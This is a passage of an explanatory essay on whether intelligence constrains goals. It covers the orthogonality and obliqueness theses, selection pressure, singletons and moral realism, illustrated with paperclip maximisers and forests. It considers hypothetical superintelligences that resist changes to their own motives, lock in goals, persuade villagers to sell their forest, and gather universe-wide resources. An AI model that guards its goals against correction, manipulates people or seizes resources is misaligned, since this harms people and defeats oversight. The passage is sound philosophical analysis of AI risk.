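Another of his arguments involves an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions and does so accurately. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to an ordinary system designed to maximise paperclips. The ordinary system asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then picks the one that produces the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Someone who believes in convergence could reply that a superintelligence that had come to value forests would refuse to explain how to clear them. But they would then have to hold that nobody can build a system that is excellent at prediction but lacks such scruples.

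These arguments are strongest against the claim that every capable agent must change in the same way. They are weaker against the claim that most will, because designers may not notice a change or know how to stop it.

### Goals that shift as understanding improves

Jessica Taylor defends the obliqueness thesis, a view between the strong form of orthogonality and full convergence. She expects values to change with intelligence, but she doesn't expect all agents to end up with the same ones. On her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* summarises her as holding that some of what we call values is tied to an agent's language, its design and its picture of what exists, so it changes as the agent's thinking improves.

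For example, suppose an agent starts with a simple idea of a tree and the goal of protecting trees. Later it learns enough biology and computing to preserve seeds in a freezer, grow wood in a tank and simulate an oak in every detail. Its original goal doesn't specify which of these count as trees, so the agent has to decide, and two equally capable agents could decide differently. Taylor thinks no known method for adapting an old goal to a new understanding of the world is satisfactory.

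If she is right, an agent's goal depends partly on its intelligence, which is a problem for the strong form. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's version, since "in principle" allows some combinations to be awkward. Critics of the wider argument reply that people who sincerely kept trying to make diamonds as they became more intelligent would face hard choices about what counts as a diamond, but would still end up making something like diamonds. On this view, an agent's goal becomes more precise as it learns, but a paperclip maximiser becomes no more likely to start caring about forests.

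Obliqueness gives little support to the hope that more capable agents will be gentler, because the changes in values it predicts could make them more destructive as well as less. An agent that began by protecting forests might decide that frozen seeds were enough, and then clear the land. An AI system that at first wanted to preserve its surroundings might stop wanting to as it learned more.

### Selection for intelligence

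*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor and predicts where goals will end up. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that aims such as gaining resources and becoming more capable don't remain mere tools for some other goal. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and argues that competition would work against it:

1. Capable agents come out of training, self-improvement and competition with other agents.
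2. A paperclip maximiser has to do everything that a successful rival does. It also has to carry the idea of a paperclip through every change in its understanding of physics, and to resist changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable.
3. This extra work costs something, so agents that directly value intelligence and keeping their options open have an advantage.
4. In the long run, the agents that remain will mostly value becoming more intelligent for its own sake.

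The essay offers humans as evidence. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and gave them drives such as curiosity and a desire for status. Combined with general intelligence, those drives led to rockets, Antarctic expeditions and abstract mathematics. The essay acknowledges that people also still enjoy food, flirting and Las Vegas. The example shows that a goal can broaden as a mind becomes more capable, but also that old goals can survive alongside new ones.

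The degree to which competition would favour intelligence-seeking agents depends on the size of the handicap in step 3. Christiano's comments on Arbital include a simple model that helps here, although he was discussing less efficient systems in general. Two projects compete to take over the world, and their productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still has about a 48 per cent chance of being the more productive.

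He points out that the handicap matters more if the randomness averages out over time. If the projects' growth compounds over many rounds, with fresh luck in each, the handicapped project's chance of being ahead is about 30 per cent after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 1,000. A small handicap would therefore rule out paperclip maximisers only if the competition were long and no early winner could end it.

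One reader of the essay doubted that competition favours intelligence. The reader argued that ants are very successful because they suit their environments, and that if small software agents could copy themselves quickly using few resources, large numbers of simple, varied agents might beat a few clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This answers the point about ants but not the one about software, which could adapt much faster than an insect species.

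Other critics think the essay attacks a claim that nobody makes. They read even the strong form as a statement about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch, with no competitors around. They say it is obvious that competition makes some goals more common than others. This is a fair defence of the strong form, unless the burden described in step 3 would also fall on a carefully designed agent. But it doesn't defend the claim the essay mainly disputes, that real training is likely to produce arbitrary goals.

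The essay's author accepts that a single agent could win before competition had time to change anything, and calls this the real crux. Bostrom calls an agent without significant rivals a singleton. It could protect its goal, as Gandhi would by refusing the pill, and no more efficient agent would be left to replace it. The author replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully foresee. That would take a lot of intelligence, and a real neural network might not keep its goal fixed while doing it.

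A paperclip maximiser would already have good reason to be intelligent if intelligence helped it stay in control, so the difficulty of ruling doesn't require it to value intelligence for its own sake. Its goal might still drift by accident, but without rivals to eliminate the less efficient results, there is no obvious reason for it to drift towards valuing intelligence. The author accepts that his view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a narrow goal early.

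Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little reason to expect that forests would survive. The author says that "no love for humans follows" and that a real superintelligence might not care whether people survive. An agent that valued intelligence would want computers, energy and materials, and could get some of these by clearing land. The world might then contain more complexity in the agent's thoughts and machinery, but much less everywhere else.

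Bostrom's analysis of resources supports the same conclusion. Even an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region of space, such as its home planet, would have reasons to collect resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to plan better and to defend that region. An agent that wanted unlimited intelligence would have even less reason to stop. The essay concludes that such an agent would use the stars to gain "higher capacity for spending stars" rather than to make paperclips, but it would use them up in either case.

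### Moral truths that motivate everyone

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would discover these truths, much as it would discover mathematical truths, and then act on them. They would expect a sufficiently capable paperclip maximiser to stop destroying living things without good reason once it realised that doing so is wrong, if it is wrong. Armstrong mentions a version based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others to be consistent.

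The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He isn't mistaken about any fact, and he knows the agony will hurt, yet Parfit considers his preference irrational. Supporters of the argument from moral realism think that preferring paperclips to happy lives is similarly senseless, and that a superintelligence would see this.

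Bostrom replies that this man could be excellent at planning, and might arrange his operations for Tuesdays with perfect efficiency. He may be irrational in some other sense, but the orthogonality thesis is only about skill at reaching goals. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might be superb at engineering and strategy without being able to fully understand those facts. Or it might understand them but have a stronger desire for something else.

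Supporters can answer that reasoning is general, so a system able to master physics and philosophy would also reason about its own goals. It probably could, but to conclude that it would change them, supporters need a further premise, which Arbital calls universalist moral internalism. This view, that knowing what is right motivates every mind that knows it, contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

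Most philosophers who call themselves internalists hold a milder view. As one Arbital reader explained it, nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being at least slightly motivated to do it. This is compatible with a paperclip maximiser, which could predict perfectly what people would call right without making any moral judgements itself. For example, it could learn how much villagers love their forest and use that knowledge to persuade them to sell it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also accepts that an agent can understand human morality completely and not adopt it.

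A reader of Armstrong's draft suggested a less direct way that capability could constrain goals. Perhaps agents can't improve themselves beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, the skill of solving confusing problems that nobody can state precisely, and perhaps this skill leads every agent that has it to the same goal. Philosophers tend to dislike anything arbitrary, so an ideal philosopher might reject every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

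Armstrong asked whether the idea would seem plausible if it were about mathematical ability. Another reader argued that an agent that clearly knew its own goal would gain nothing, by its own standards, from abandoning that goal because it was arbitrary. People may look for the right goal partly because they can't see clearly what they already want. The first reader replied that people may not have definite goals, and that evolution might nearly always produce agents like this. If so, the suggestion is more plausible for agents with vague, conflicting motives than for an ideal paperclip maximiser. Trained neural networks may well have such motives, but it is still a guess that reflection would lead them all to the same answer.

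*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* grants that Hume's argument is strong when applied to an agent's final goal, but considers it weak when applied to how the agent pursues that goal. For instance, an agent might want only paperclips and still refuse to lie or steal to get them. It may refuse because liars lose customers, in which case it is still following its original goal. But if it would refuse even when lying was safe and profitable, it values honesty for its own sake, which is a second final goal.

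Even if moral truths exist and every capable agent acts on them, whether the forest survives depends on what those truths are. If only pleasure and pain matter, the agent might replace the forest with whatever use of the land produced the most pleasure. It might also clear the forest if it concluded that most of the animals there feel more pain than pleasure. If people's freedom matters most, the forest is safe as long as people want it more than a motorway. The agent would have a direct moral reason to keep species or ecosystems only if they matter in themselves.

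Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 80 per cent confident that moral truths exist, and gives a 30 per cent chance that all capable agents would then act on them and a 40 per cent chance that these truths favour leaving ecosystems alone. All three claims must hold for moral truth to save the forest, so the probabilities multiply to less than 10 per cent.
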